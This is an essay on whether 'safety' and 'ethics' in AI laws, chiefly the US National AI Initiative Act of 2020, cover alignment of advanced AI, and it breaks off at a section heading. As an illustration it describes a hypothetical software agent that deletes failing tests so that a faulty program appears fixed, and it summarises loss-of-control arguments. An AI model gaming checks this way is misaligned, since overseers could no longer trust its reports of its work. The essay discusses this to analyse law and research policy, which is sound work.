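# What "safety" and "ethics" cover in AI laws: harms from systems in use, or the alignment of advanced AI

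## Two kinds of AI risk, and how a vague legal word gets its meaning

In recent years, legislators and officials in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and China have written the words "safe" and "ethical" into laws and public programmes on artificial intelligence (AI). Some defined the words, but many did not, and an undefined "safety" can mean two things. One is preventing harm to people from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, accidents and wrong answers. The other is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, especially when the system is too capable for anyone to check it step by step. The choice between these meanings affects which researchers can get public money under a law and which companies have duties under it.

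### Two examples

Suppose a company uses ten years of its own hiring decisions to train a model that sorts job applications. Most of the people it hired were men. The model learns which features of an application went with being hired, and some of those features only indicate that the applicant is a man, so it rejects women whom a fair-minded recruiter would have interviewed. Nobody at the company asked for this. The harm falls on particular people and already has a name in discrimination law, and an auditor can find it by comparing rejection rates for men and women with similar qualifications.

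Now suppose the same company asks a software agent (an AI system that carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one) to repair a faulty program. The company measures success by the share of automated tests that the program passes. The agent deletes the tests that fail, which meets the target without repairing the program.

The worry about advanced AI, meaning systems at or beyond the present frontier of general capability, is that engineers will at some point be unable to find a system's faults by looking at its code. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out the usual argument. As systems become more capable, they will work towards more distant goals without supervision. Those goals are likely to conflict with human flourishing, because gathering resources first helps an agent achieve almost any goal. The eventual result is loss of control, meaning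 that a system's developer or user can no longer direct, correct or stop what it does. Some researchers therefore work on ways for people to supervise a system that knows more than they do. In one proposal, called debate, the system defends its answer against a challenger (often a copy of itself), and a person judges who won.

The important difference between the hiring model and the agent is how far the people responsible can detect the fault and undo it. A good deal of policy writing calls the first a present problem and the second a future one, but that division does not hold up well. Proponents of the argument about advanced AI support it with cases from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and the cases that Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite go back to 2016. In some of them the designers rewarded the wrong thing, and in others the system learned a goal that matched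 the designers' wishes during training but not afterwards. Systems far weaker than today's were already misaligned in this sense. The hiring model arguably is too, because the company wanted good employees but trained the model to find people who resembled earlier recruits.

Published research is also hard to divide into near-term and long-term risks. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and sorted them by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, a category that includes corrigibility (an agent's readiness to accept correction). They concluded that the split between near-term and long-term problems may oversimplify the field, since the same concepts appear in both. Their ranking calls for some caution because they searched mainly peer-reviewed work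 up to November 2023 and left out the online forums where much discussion of alignment takes place.

Three readings of "safety" or "ethics" in a law are then possible:

- On the deployed-systems reading, the word covers only the harms of systems already in use. The hiring model falls inside it.
- On the inclusive reading, the word covers those harms and the alignment of advanced AI as well.
- On the advanced-AI reading, the word covers mainly severe risks from the most capable models, and the hiring model drops out or sits at the edge.

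The test-deleting agent is an awkward case for the deployed-systems reading. The agent is in use and has done damage, so an official who holds that reading could fund research to fix it. But the official would not fund research on whether the same fix would work on a system whose output nobody can check.

### What "safety" and "ethics" meant before AI law

Drafters usually work with words that already have a meaning in law. In product-safety law, "safety" concerns whether a product, typically a toy, car or medicine already on sale, injures people when they use it as its maker could expect. A legislator who comes to AI from that field will tend to see AI as another product.

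Engineers use "safety" more broadly and more precisely. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes the engineering convention, in which safety is protection from unintended harm and security is protection from harm that an adversary intends. The paper illustrates this with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum (a short number computed from the message) lets the receiver detect accidental corruption. It does not protect against someone who alters the message on purpose, because they can recompute the checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

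When they apply this to AI, a medical system can be secure against data theft but still unsafe because of its biases. Their definition of AI safety also covers existential threats from systems with misaligned objectives. The engineering sense therefore separates risks by intent, not by severity or by when the harm might occur. A drafter who adopts it more or less adopts the inclusive reading, but puts deliberate attacks under a separate heading.

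According to Lin and colleagues, the research field called "AI safety" formed around worries, prominent from the mid-2000s, about hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. An influential 2016 paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", turned attention to accidents in machine-learning systems, and by 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* also covered malicious use. The best definition is still disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that many researchers would agree that AI safety means preventing harm from AI, yet often treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to it.

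"Ethics" is at least as vague. In a university, an ethics committee looks at research conduct, such as whether the people in a study gave consent, and a law that funds "ethical AI research" might cover only that. In AI, the word more often brings to mind the research community on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, which studies algorithmic bias, threats to privacy and the concentration of power in private hands. Both uses fit the reading that the law is about harms from systems in use. But some writers also use "ethics" for the work of getting human values into a system's goals, and Lin and colleagues list "ethical alignment" among the concerns of AI safety. A researcher could cite that use to argue that "ethics" covers the control of advanced AI, but an official would not have to agree.

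### How lawyers settle a vague word

The simplest way to give a vague word a legal meaning is to define it in the statute. The definition overrides ordinary usage, so a legislature can define "safety" to include or exclude discrimination. If the definition uses other vague words, those words need interpreting too.

When a law doesn't define a word, US judges look at the words around it, using two old rules of thumb. Under *noscitur a sociis* ("it is known by its associates"), a word in a list takes some of its meaning from the other items. Under *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), a general phrase at the end of a list, which lawyers call a residual clause, covers only things of the same sort as the specific items before it.

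A statute might fund research on "bias, privacy, accuracy and other safety issues". A lawyer who favours the deployed-systems reading would argue that bias, privacy and accuracy are all faults of systems in use, so "other safety issues" must be too. A lawyer on the other side would describe the class as "ways in which AI fails the people it serves", which easily includes alignment. The rule confines a judge to the class but provides no method for deciding how broadly to describe it, and most of the argument is about that.

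Judges may also ask what the legislature was trying to achieve, and some consult committee reports and debates. This material has little force in spending matters. Two congressional committees each recommended how the immigration service should distribute new posts under its 1979 budget. GAO's *B-193282*, a decision by the audit office of Congress, concluded that the service had to follow neither set of recommendations, and noted that neither committee had put its recommendations into the legislation. By the same reasoning, a funding agency would normally be free to disagree with a sponsor's speech or report explaining that "safe AI" includes alignment.

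Finally, Congress can let an agency define a term. US nuclear law requires notice of any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and Congress left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation. The Supreme Court cites this example in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which now governs how US courts treat an agency's interpretation of a statute.

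For forty years before that decision, courts followed a test from *Chevron*, a 1984 case about whether the Environmental Protection Agency could treat a group of pollution-emitting devices as a single "stationary source". The judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if the judge would have chosen a different one or the agency had earlier taken a different view. Under that test, an agency enforcing an undefined duty of "AI safety" might have applied the deployed-systems reading under one president and the advanced-AI reading under the next, and won in court both times.

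In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice Roberts based the ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how agencies act and how courts review them. He held that judges must decide for themselves the best reading of a statute. They may still draw on the agency's view, especially if the agency formed it around the time the statute was enacted and has kept to it since.

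Sometimes, though, the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency discretion. The judge then only sets the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned its way to a decision. Congress may delegate expressly, as it did with nuclear hazards, or through an elastic word, such as the Court's own examples, "appropriate" and "reasonable". Because a residual clause such as "and other appropriate societal issues" contains the word "appropriate", a judge could well read it as letting the agency choose.

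### Why agencies usually decide what a funding statute means

This helps only someone who can get the question in front of a judge, which depends on the type of law. A regulatory statute puts duties on companies. A company facing a fine because it ignored alignment will argue that "safety" never covered alignment, and the court has to rule. In a funding statute, Congress tells agencies what research to support, so no company has anything to contest. A researcher whose subject the agency left out may have a grievance, but faces an obstacle in *Lincoln v. Vigil*, a unanimous 1993 Supreme Court decision.

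According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Indian Health Service received a lump sum from Congress each year for the health care of Native Americans. In 1978 it set aside about $292,000 to plan and develop a pilot project for disabled children in the Southwest. The resulting programme ran until 1985, with a staff of 11 to 16 who made monthly visits from Albuquerque to communities in the region. Congress never passed a provision on the programme, though officials reported on it repeatedly and a House committee said it was pleased with the results. The Service then ended the clinics and reassigned the staff to nationwide work. Children who had been eligible for treatment sued, and two lower courts held that judges could review the decision.

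The Supreme Court reversed. The APA excludes review of decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion, and Justice Souter held that these include how to divide a lump sum. He wrote that such a sum is meant to let an agency adapt to changing circumstances, and that the agency is better placed to weigh resources and priorities when choosing between programmes. The relevant statutes dealt with Indian health only in general terms, and years of reports to Congress had created no legal obligation.

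Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) keep the decision's limits in *Lincoln v. Vigil*, their edited version of the opinion for students. Congress can always restrict the use of the money in the statute itself. An agency that ignores what Congress expects may face political consequences. Courts decline to review the spending only while the agency uses the lump sum for "permissible statutory objectives". The full opinion also leaves room for constitutional claims.

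If Congress gave an agency a lump sum for "research on safe AI" instead of Indian health, the agency could spend it all on bias and reliability. An alignment researcher would have great difficulty showing that bias research is an impermissible objective. A decision to fund only alignment would be just as hard to challenge. Either choice would be a budget decision rather than a ruling on what "safe" means, but the effect on grant applicants would be much the same. The reliable way for Congress to get a particular reading is to reserve money for that subject by name.

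Scholars have criticised the rule. *Second-Class Administrative Law* (Lawrence, 2024) argues that nobody has properly defined lump-sum allocation, and that the Court invented the "tradition" of refusing review that it relied on. *Contracts, Grants, and the Limits of Executive Discretion* (Woolhandler, 2026) finds that courts traditionally did bar the government from acting arbitrarily in contracts and grants. Judges will review spending-related decisions where Congress has been specific. In *Pacito v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the government's claim that courts could not review its actions on refugee resettlement, because the Refugee Act describes the resettlement programmes in some detail.

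The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal funder of research, falls somewhere in between. It makes about 11,000 grants a year, according to a court document published by Democracy Forward (2025). Congress requires it to judge proposals on "intellectual merit" and "broader impacts". These statutory criteria are broad enough that a competent proposal on either hiring bias or loss of control could meet them.

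Lawsuits over cancelled grants face a second obstacle, the limits on which courts can hear them. In April 2025 the NSF and two other agencies ended grants to University of California researchers by form letter. The Ninth Circuit held in *Thakur v. Trump* (2026) that the researchers' claim of arbitrary treatment was in essence a demand for money under a contract, which an ordinary federal trial court probably has no power to hear. The judges therefore didn't decide whether the terminations were reviewable at all. They did uphold an order to reinstate grants that the agencies had ended over views the recipients seemed to express on diversity and environmental justice, since those terminations probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

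Both points remain in dispute. Government lawyers argued again in August 2026 that the law leaves grant terminations to agency discretion (*Fed. Defs.' Motion for Summary Judgment and Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion*). The Department of Justice has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment stops officials from considering the viewpoints that a research project furthers (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

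A researcher may have a better chance of challenging a general policy than a single refusal. The Supreme Court let the National Institutes of Health (NIH) end grants for the time being but left in place a lower court's ruling against the internal guidance on what NIH staff should not fund, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's note *Supreme Court Stays District Court Order Vacating NIH Grant Terminations*. By analogy, a written instruction that "safety" excludes alignment would be easier to challenge than a run of unexplained rejections, though agencies seldom need to write such an instruction.

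### Purpose and recitals in EU law

Judges in the European Union consider a law's purpose more regularly. In what is called purposive interpretation, they read a provision in light of its wording, its context and the aims of the law it belongs to, partly because EU legislation exists in 24 equally authentic languages whose wording does not always match. The aims are usually easy to find, since an EU law opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain why the legislators adopted it. In a passage of case law on waste, included in a dataset on Hugging Face, the court interprets the word "discard" in light of the directive's fundamental aim of protecting health and the environment, which it takes from the third recital.

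A recital still has limited force. The standard authority is *Nilsson* (Case C-162/97, decided in 1998 and published by BAILII), a case about bull semen. Swedish authorities objected to Belgian Blue cattle, a breed with a gene for extreme muscle growth that often makes Caesarean births necessary. An EU directive barred member states from refusing semen from bulls that another member state had properly accepted for breeding, but its fourth recital said that "any impairment of the pedigree must be avoided". A Swedish court asked whether those words allowed Sweden to refuse the semen. The Court of Justice answered that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify a departure from the actual provisions. It also read the recital together with the directive and found no contradiction, because the directive's own system of tests was the means of protecting the pedigree.

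A recital can thus help a judge choose between two possible meanings of the binding text, but it cannot create a duty or an exception that the text lacks. The EU AI Act's language on control and "alignment with human intent" is in recital 110. A company therefore could not breach it, though a court could use it to decide what a vaguer word in a binding article covers.

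## The US National AI Initiative Act of 2020

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 is a funding statute that directs US civilian agencies to support AI research and education. It applies mainly to the government and not to private companies, according to AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), an entry in an online collection of AI laws. Congress used the words "safety" and "ethical" several times in the act without defining either, so all three readings can be tested against its text.

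### How the Act became law

Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas and five colleagues introduced the first version, H.R. 6216 (U.S. House of Representatives, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, 2020), on 12 March 2020, and the House sent it to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Congress did not pass it as a separate law but included a revised version as Division E of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2021, the yearly law that sets military policy and authorises military spending.

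AI proposals often take this route. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe the defence act as one of the few bills that Congress has to pass every year, which makes it attractive to people with AI proposals. Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2021), a note for lawyers, said that many of the AI provisions built on earlier bills from the same Congress, and called the provisions the most substantial federal AI legislation up to then.

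President Trump vetoed the defence act on 23 December 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Emerging Technologies Gain Support* (2021). The Senate completed the override on New Year's Day, authorising $741 billion for defence, as Vanian reported in *3 things to watch for in A.I. in 2021* (2021). Eleven days later the White House launched the office that the Act required, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *National Defense Authorization Act Propels National Strategy on AI Development* (2021).

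The bill ran to 4,517 pages, according to *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021), a guide by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Members who voted for it were voting on the whole military budget, so it would be hard to show from their votes what anyone understood by "safety" in Division E. An interpreter has to rely mostly on the words and on how they changed between March and December.

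### What Congress authorised

The enacted text is now chapter 119 of title 15 of the United States Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). It requires the President to set up an initiative with four purposes: to support US leadership in AI research, to support US leadership in the development and use of "trustworthy" AI, to prepare the workforce, and to coordinate research among civilian agencies, the military and the intelligence services.

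The Act created an office in the White House as a point of contact, and an interagency committee to coordinate agencies' programmes. The interagency committee had two years to write a strategic plan for federal AI work and must update it at least every three years. A separate committee, with members from universities, companies, civil society and federal laboratories, advises the President and the White House office.

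Congress authorised $4.8 billion over five years for research and education at the National Science Foundation (NSF), with the yearly amount rising from $868 million in fiscal year 2021 to about $1.06 billion in 2025. It also authorised about $1.15 billion for the Department of Energy's AI research programme over the same period. An authorisation only permits spending, and a separate appropriations law must provide the money. Neither sum has a share reserved for safety, ethics or alignment, so the agencies largely decide how much to spend on each, for the reasons the Supreme Court gave in *Lincoln v. Vigil*. The yearly authorisations ended in 2025, but the initiative runs until 1 January 2031.

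### The generic reading, and the definition of AI

Soon after the Act became law, an online commentary for readers concerned about AGI interpreted the Act's references to ethics and safety generically, as concerning machine learning and its uses. Typical subjects would be robots that work alongside people or the error rate of a system that assesses military targets, not the alignment of a future AGI's values. This is the deployed-systems reading, although the commentary did not apply it very strictly. It also identified the Act's research institutes as the clearest opportunity to fund the kind of safety work its readers cared about.

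On this reading, Congress was mostly thinking of ordinary machine learning, and the Act's wording does not cover alignment. These two claims are easy to confuse, but the first could be true even if the second is false. The second would matter far more to a grant applicant.

Congress defined eleven terms in section 9401, at the start of the United States Code chapter. It defined artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". It did not define "safety", "ethical", "trustworthy" or "artificial general intelligence" there, but elsewhere in the defence act it told the federal standards agency, NIST, to produce common definitions of terms such as safety.

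The term "human-defined" in the Act's definition of artificial intelligence doesn't exclude the misaligned systems that alignment researchers fear. A defender of the narrow reading might argue that it does, because those systems work towards goals of their own rather than a purpose that a person gave them. But their designers also gave them objectives, and either specified the wrong ones or built a system that learned something else in training. If a system stopped being "artificial intelligence" whenever it departed from what its designers wanted, faulty software would fall outside the Act as soon as it went wrong.

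The Act's definition of artificial intelligence sets no upper limit on capability. A system that matched people at most intellectual tasks would still make decisions for human-defined objectives, so the Act would count research on it as artificial intelligence research. The definition does not settle whether keeping such a system under control counts as a "safety" issue.

### The list of issues in the interagency plan

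The most relevant list is in section 9413, which specifies what the interagency plan must contain. The plan must set goals, priorities and metrics for how agencies will support research on "ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security, bias, and other appropriate societal issues".

The neighbouring words support the narrow reading. Legal disputes, environmental damage and bias mostly arise once people are using AI. The closing phrase refers to *other* societal issues, which implies that the six named kinds are societal too, and a societal issue is most naturally one that arises when a society adopts a technology. A delivery robot that injures a pedestrian clearly raises such an issue, while the question of whether a debate between two copies of a model would expose a hidden flaw looks more like a problem in computer science. On this reading, the closing phrase covers subjects such as unemployment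 or misinformation, but not the theory of machine goals.

The reply is that the six items have little in common except that each is a way AI could harm people or cause them trouble, and loss of control would do that on a very large scale. Environmental issues don't fit well in a class limited to present harms, because much environmental research is about damage that will take decades to appear. Anyone who still excluded alignment from "safety" would have to explain why it doesn't fall under "other appropriate societal issues". The word "appropriate" also suggests that Congress left the choice to the agencies.

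The Act does not separate "safety" from "security" consistently, which weakens a further argument that "safety" covers alignment. Congress listed the two separately, as engineers do, and under the engineers' convention the unintended harm done by a misaligned system would fall under safety. But in the Department of Energy's programme, the drafters made security a part of "safety and robustness".

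Other lists in the Act vary in the same unsystematic way. The advisory committee has to consider whether the initiative adequately addresses "ethical, legal, safety, security, and other appropriate societal issues", a list that doesn't mention bias or the environment. The omission clearly doesn't prevent the committee from addressing bias, since Congress also told its subcommittee on law enforcement to give advice on bias. A judge should therefore be wary of any interpretation that depends on exactly which words appear next to "safety".

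On balance, the list is broad enough to include alignment, so the claim about scope fails here. But alignment researchers gain little from this. A committee could lawfully include alignment in the plan, though it could very probably also cover only accidents and reliability, because those are safety issues too. The clause also governs the contents of a plan and doesn't entitle anyone to a grant.

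### Sector institutes and cross-cutting institutes

Congress was more specific about research institutes. Section 9431 lets agencies fund two types. The first works on AI in a sector such as health, education, agriculture or energy. It must include a component on safety, ethics and similar concerns, but only as far as these are "relevant to the application of artificial intelligence in that sector". The second works on "a cross-cutting challenge for artificial intelligence systems, including trustworthiness, or foundational science".

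The deployed-systems reading clearly fits sector institutes better. An institute for AI in agriculture might study whether an autonomous tractor can detect a person in a field, or whether a model that recommends pesticide doses fails on unfamiliar crops. An applicant who proposed to devote the safety component to controlling systems more capable than any that exist today would have trouble connecting that work to farming.

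The Act doesn't limit the cross-cutting institutes to applications in this way. An institute that studies whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do would fit under "trustworthiness", and probably also under "foundational science". This difference in wording also supports the inclusive reading elsewhere in the Act. Judges usually presume that a legislature means different things when it uses different words in related provisions. In the sector clause, Congress confined safety to the application of AI, but it didn't attach that limit to the interagency plan.

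The weakness of the cross-cutting clause is that it does not require safety work. Only sector institutes must have a safety component. A cross-cutting institute could spend all five years of its initial award on the mathematics of learning without studying safety. The Act therefore requires safety research at the institutes that study deployed systems, but only allows it at those that could study alignment.

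### Ethics at the NSF and "control" at the Department of Energy

The NSF section has a subsection headed "Ethics" that at first seems to go against the deployed-systems reading. Congress declared there that new fields of research such as AI may carry risks, including risks to safety, which "might be apparent as early as the basic research stage". It also said that considering these risks when designing and reviewing research may help prevent harm. Basic research comes long before deployment, so Congress was not thinking only of products in use.

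Yet the subsection deals with how scientists should conduct research, not with which research the NSF should fund. It is closer to the work of a university ethics committee than to either of the meanings in dispute. Such a policy might require someone who builds a more capable learning algorithm to think about its misuse, but it would not fund alignment research. The declaration is also a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion.

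The rest of the section also uses "ethics" to mean an academic field. The NSF must offer fellowships to faculty in the social sciences, ethics, law and related fields who want to start projects in "technology ethics" with AI researchers. Scholars of fairness and privacy are the obvious candidates, though a philosopher who works on which values an AI system should have could also apply. An engineer who tests methods of control might not qualify, however good the project.

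The NSF's general duty to fund research is wider. It covers AI systems "and related areas", including fields that contribute to "the development and deployment of trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Because this wording includes development as well as deployment, a programme officer could easily fund alignment research under it.

The Act's wording comes closest to alignment in section 9461, which requires the Secretary of Energy to award funding for research on topics that include "safety and robustness, including assurance, verification, validation, security, and control". In engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification matches what people need. The agent that deleted failing tests would pass verification, because it met its target, but fail validation. This is a small example of an alignment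 failure, and research on preventing it fits the clause well.

"Control" is more ambiguous. To an alignment researcher it suggests that people can correct or stop a system. To an engineer at a power station it means keeping a physical process within limits, and the same section uses it in roughly that sense in another item, on "operation and control systems" that enhance automated decision-making. A lawyer for the deployed-systems reading would say that the word should mean the same thing in both items. But in that other item AI helps to run something else, while in this one the AI system itself has to be trustworthy. The programme's purpose is also limited to making AI more reliable for work relevant to the department's mission.

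### Where Congress named AGI

The Act's concerns seem to have included AGI. Section 9414 lists "the state of the science around artificial intelligence, including progress toward artificial general intelligence" among the subjects on which the advisory committee makes recommendations. The clause was already in the U.S. House of Representatives bill of March 2020, so it was not a late addition during negotiations over the defence act.

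The early commentary did not mention the Act's words on AGI. This may well be because it reproduced Stanford HAI's summary, whose paragraph on the advisory committee refers to "the state of the science around AI" but leaves out those words.

The clause can support opposite conclusions about the rest of the Act. Someone who reads the Act as concerned with deployed systems would point out that Congress knew the term AGI, used it once for an advisory body, and left it out of every provision that directs research. If judges presume that different wording has a different meaning, the research provisions are about something other than AGI. The subject of the clause is also "progress", a word that suggests achievement. The clause comes two items after one on US competitiveness and does not mention danger.

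The word "including" supports the other side. Congress treated progress towards AGI as one part of the science of artificial intelligence, so the unqualified term "artificial intelligence" in the research provisions already covered AGI, and Congress had no need to mention it separately. The comparison with the research list is also a little unfair, because AGI is a level of capability and one would not expect to find it in a list of problems such as safety, security and bias.

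The second argument seems better on what the agencies *may* fund, but it doesn't show what they must fund. Congress required an advisory committee of people outside government to give advice about AGI and to consider whether the initiative adequately addresses safety. The interagency committee has to "take into consideration" the advisory committee's recommendations when it writes its plan. The advisory committee could therefore report that AGI was getting closer and recommend research on keeping it under control, and the interagency committee could consider the recommendation and decline it, without either committee violating the Act.

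If Congress had put the same words in the research duties of the NSF or the Energy Department, an agency that funded nothing connected with AGI would have had to explain itself to Congress, and an applicant could have cited the statute. But agencies might also have used a research clause on "progress toward" AGI to fund attempts to build it. Only an express reference to the safety or control of AGI would have made clear that the clause meant alignment research.

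### What Congress cut and added

H.R. 6216 contained much more detail about research at the NSF. It listed ten areas in which the agency could make grants, and the last was "qualitative and quantitative forecasting of future capabilities, applications, and impacts". This was the item in the bill most clearly about systems that did not yet exist. The table compares the provisions in the House bill and the United States Code that matter most for the meaning of safety and ethics.

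| Subject | Bill of March 2020 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| NSF research on forecasting AI capabilities | Listed as a possible area | Removed |
| NSF research on safety, robustness and control | Listed as a possible area | Removed |
| NSF research on explainability and reducing bias | Listed as possible areas | Removed |
| Energy Department research on safety, robustness and control | Required | Kept |
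| Issues in the interagency plan | No mention of bias | "Bias" added |
| Advice on progress towards AGI | Required | Kept |
| Advice on AI in law enforcement | None | New subcommittee |
| Ethics statements in grant proposals | Compulsory | Report on options only |

The enacted NSF section replaces the ten areas with a single sentence. It keeps the phrase about trustworthy AI and all of an item on applying AI to scientific discovery and societal challenges. It omits the other details, including an item on the "societal, ethical, safety, education, workforce, and security implications" of AI that mentioned effects on historically marginalised groups.

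Congress seems to have removed forecasting and control from the NSF list to shorten the section, although neither text contains an explanation. Some judges treat the removal of words from a bill as a sign that Congress rejected the idea behind them, and an opponent of alignment funding could make that argument here. But the same edit removed bias and explainability, and Congress clearly did not reject research on bias, which it added by name to the interagency plan. Congress also kept the "safety and robustness" wording for the Department of Energy, which suggests it did not deliberately exclude control.

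The cut probably changed little about what the NSF could lawfully fund. The original list only gave areas that research "may include", and forecasting AI capabilities is, on any ordinary understanding, research on "artificial intelligence systems and related areas". But applicants lost a line in a statute that they could quote to a programme officer, which could still matter because the NSF already receives far more good proposals than it can fund.

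The additions support the deployed-systems reading better than the cuts do. Between March and December, Congress wrote civil rights and disability rights organisations into the provisions on public outreach, the advisory committee and the research institutes. It created the subcommittee on law enforcement, which must advise on facial recognition, and asked the advisory committee to consider who is responsible when an AI system violates existing law. All of this concerns AI that police forces, companies and agencies were already using. Congress added nothing comparable on loss of control. The early commentary was therefore largely right about the Act's emphasis, but the additions appear alongside the word "safety" and do not narrow its meaning.

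The change to ethics statements may have had the largest practical effect. H.R. 6216 would have given the NSF 18 months to start requiring an ethics statement with any funding proposal, and its director would have had to consider the statement before making an award. The statement could have described foreseeable risks to society, including ways the research might "intentionally or unintentionally cause significant societal harm", and how to reduce them. The bill placed a similar requirement on the Department of Energy.

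This requirement would have applied to advanced AI differently from research funding. A team seeking money to build more capable agents might have had to discuss whether people could still correct them. That would have depended on the director, whom the bill required to issue guidance on what counts as a foreseeable or quantifiable risk. A director who thought loss of control too speculative could have left it out, and most statements would then have dealt with privacy, bias and misuse.

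In the enacted version, the NSF and the Department of Energy only had to report to Congress on options for requiring an ethics or risk statement from all or some applicants. Each report was due six months after the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a study on the governance of computing research, but the Act set no date for that study.

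## US research plans and grants under the Act

Three kinds of document come between the Act and a research grant. A national plan sets out what the federal agencies together should study. Each year, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and Office of Management and Budget (OMB) write to agencies about which research to favour in their next budgets. Finally, an agency publishes a call for proposals, or solicitation, that states which research is in scope and how much money is available. Different officials write these documents at different times, and may use "safety" to mean different things.

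### The plans of 2016 and 2019

The first national plan, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, came out in 2016, four years before the Act. It came from the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy. In the opening pages, the Council observed that AI had moved from science fiction into daily life, but it also wanted to look beyond near-term capabilities.

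The Council called designing "human-AI ethics and value alignment" into systems "an open research area". Six years later, GCRI (2022), an institute that studies global catastrophic risks, quoted the sentence and agreed with it in comments to OSTP. The comments also mention media websites whose recommendation algorithms increase engagement by promoting extremist political content. This is both a harm from deployed systems and a small failure of alignment, because the algorithms optimize for a measurable target that differs from what people want from a news source.

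The 2016 wording is some evidence against a narrow reading of "ethical" in the Act, because officials had already treated ethics and value alignment as one design problem when Congress told them to plan for "ethical" issues. But Congress did not adopt that wording as a definition, and later plans did not have to repeat it.

The first Trump administration updated the plan in 2019, after an executive order directing agencies to prioritize AI research in their yearly budgets. According to the White House's *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), the expected benefits included better healthcare, safer transport and higher crop yields. The update kept the seven strategies from 2016 and added one on partnerships with industry and universities, as the privacy group EPIC reported in *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019). Strategy 3 covered the ethical, legal and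 societal implications of AI, and Strategy 4 covered safety and security.

The division between Strategies 3 and 4 predates the Act. Research on discrimination belongs under Strategy 3 and research on software faults under Strategy 4, but alignment research could go under either, since it concerns both which values a system should have and whether the system will behave as intended.

### The 2023 plan and its paragraph on long-term risks

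The Act called for a plan by January 2023. The National Science and Technology Council published its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) that May. The update kept the eight existing strategies and added a ninth on international cooperation, so ethics and safety had separate headings under three presidents.

Unlike Congress, the Council defined its terms. Safety, in its definition, means reducing the chance that a system causes "new harm", while security means keeping watch over the system's integrity. Both definitions come from the report of a workshop on AI trustworthiness.

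The plan's wording supports the inclusive reading. Its definition of safety sets no limit on how capable a system is or when the harm might occur, so it covers loss of control. The Council evidently meant it to cover bias too, because the same chapter lists bias among the "safety and security concerns" that large models raise. The word "new" leaves some room for doubt, since a strict reader could say that a hiring model trained on discriminatory past decisions continues an old harm instead of producing a new one.

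Only the last of the four paragraphs under "Building Safe AI" in Strategy 4 is about long-term risks, and it is about ninety words long. In it, the Council names the existential risk associated with AGI, which might come about "through self-modifying AI or other means". It also warns that AI could become so entangled in daily life that it causes large societal or environmental problems nobody can now predict. The third risk it names is specification gaming, in which a system learns to meet numerical requirements without doing the task that people wanted. The Council adds that these risks are hard to quantify and need more research.

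Other subjects get much more space:

- Strategy 3, on ethical, legal and societal implications, takes up four pages. They cover bias, privacy, accountability, explanation, the future of work and unequal access to AI.
- Strategies 5 and 6 take up nine pages between them. They deal with datasets, computing resources, testing, standards and benchmarks.
- The security half of Strategy 4 has four paragraphs, the same number as the safety half. They describe particular attacks, such as manipulating training data, and particular methods, such as having trusted partners attack a system to find its weaknesses.

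The plan's lack of detail on long-term risks is probably more important than page counts, which are only a rough guide to what agencies will fund. A programme officer looking to fund security work could take several topics straight from the plan, but the paragraph on long-term risks identifies problems without proposing research on them. The summary of Strategy 4 at the front of the document mentions testing, validation, verification and cybersecurity, but not long-term risks.

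The Council was also wrong to class specification gaming as a long-term risk. The Council's description fits the software agent that deleted failing tests, and researchers had recorded similar cases in reinforcement learning by 2016. An official who relied on the plan could have delayed work on a fault that systems already had.

The plan does refer to alignment elsewhere, but in different senses. Under Strategy 3, the Council called for "values-aligned" systems, meaning systems designed with privacy, fairness and accountability in mind. In the security part of Strategy 4, it listed metrics for "goal alignment" as an open question. An applicant could quote either passage, but no part of the plan covers alignment as a single subject.

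Some of the methods the Council recommended would help with alignment, although it proposed them for other reasons. It wanted formal methods that set bounds on a system's behaviour, and better ways to inspect and explain models. It also warned that a "human in the loop" does not reliably catch errors. Researchers who study how people could supervise a more capable system start from much the same problem.

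The plan also supports building more general systems. Strategy 1 includes a section on research into "scalable general-purpose AI systems". When OSTP asked for advice on the update, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recommended caution about long-term research that could produce "general purpose" or "human-like" AI. The Council kept the subject in the plan, where it is a more definite part than the risk from AGI.

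Three months later the White House set its research priorities for the 2025 budget. Axios (2023) reported that "trustworthy" AI came first, and that agencies were to seek money for work to counter threats to truth and democracy, safety and security, privacy, civil rights and economic opportunity. Safety is one of several items on that list, and most of the others concern AI's effects on society.

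### The NSF's programme on safe systems

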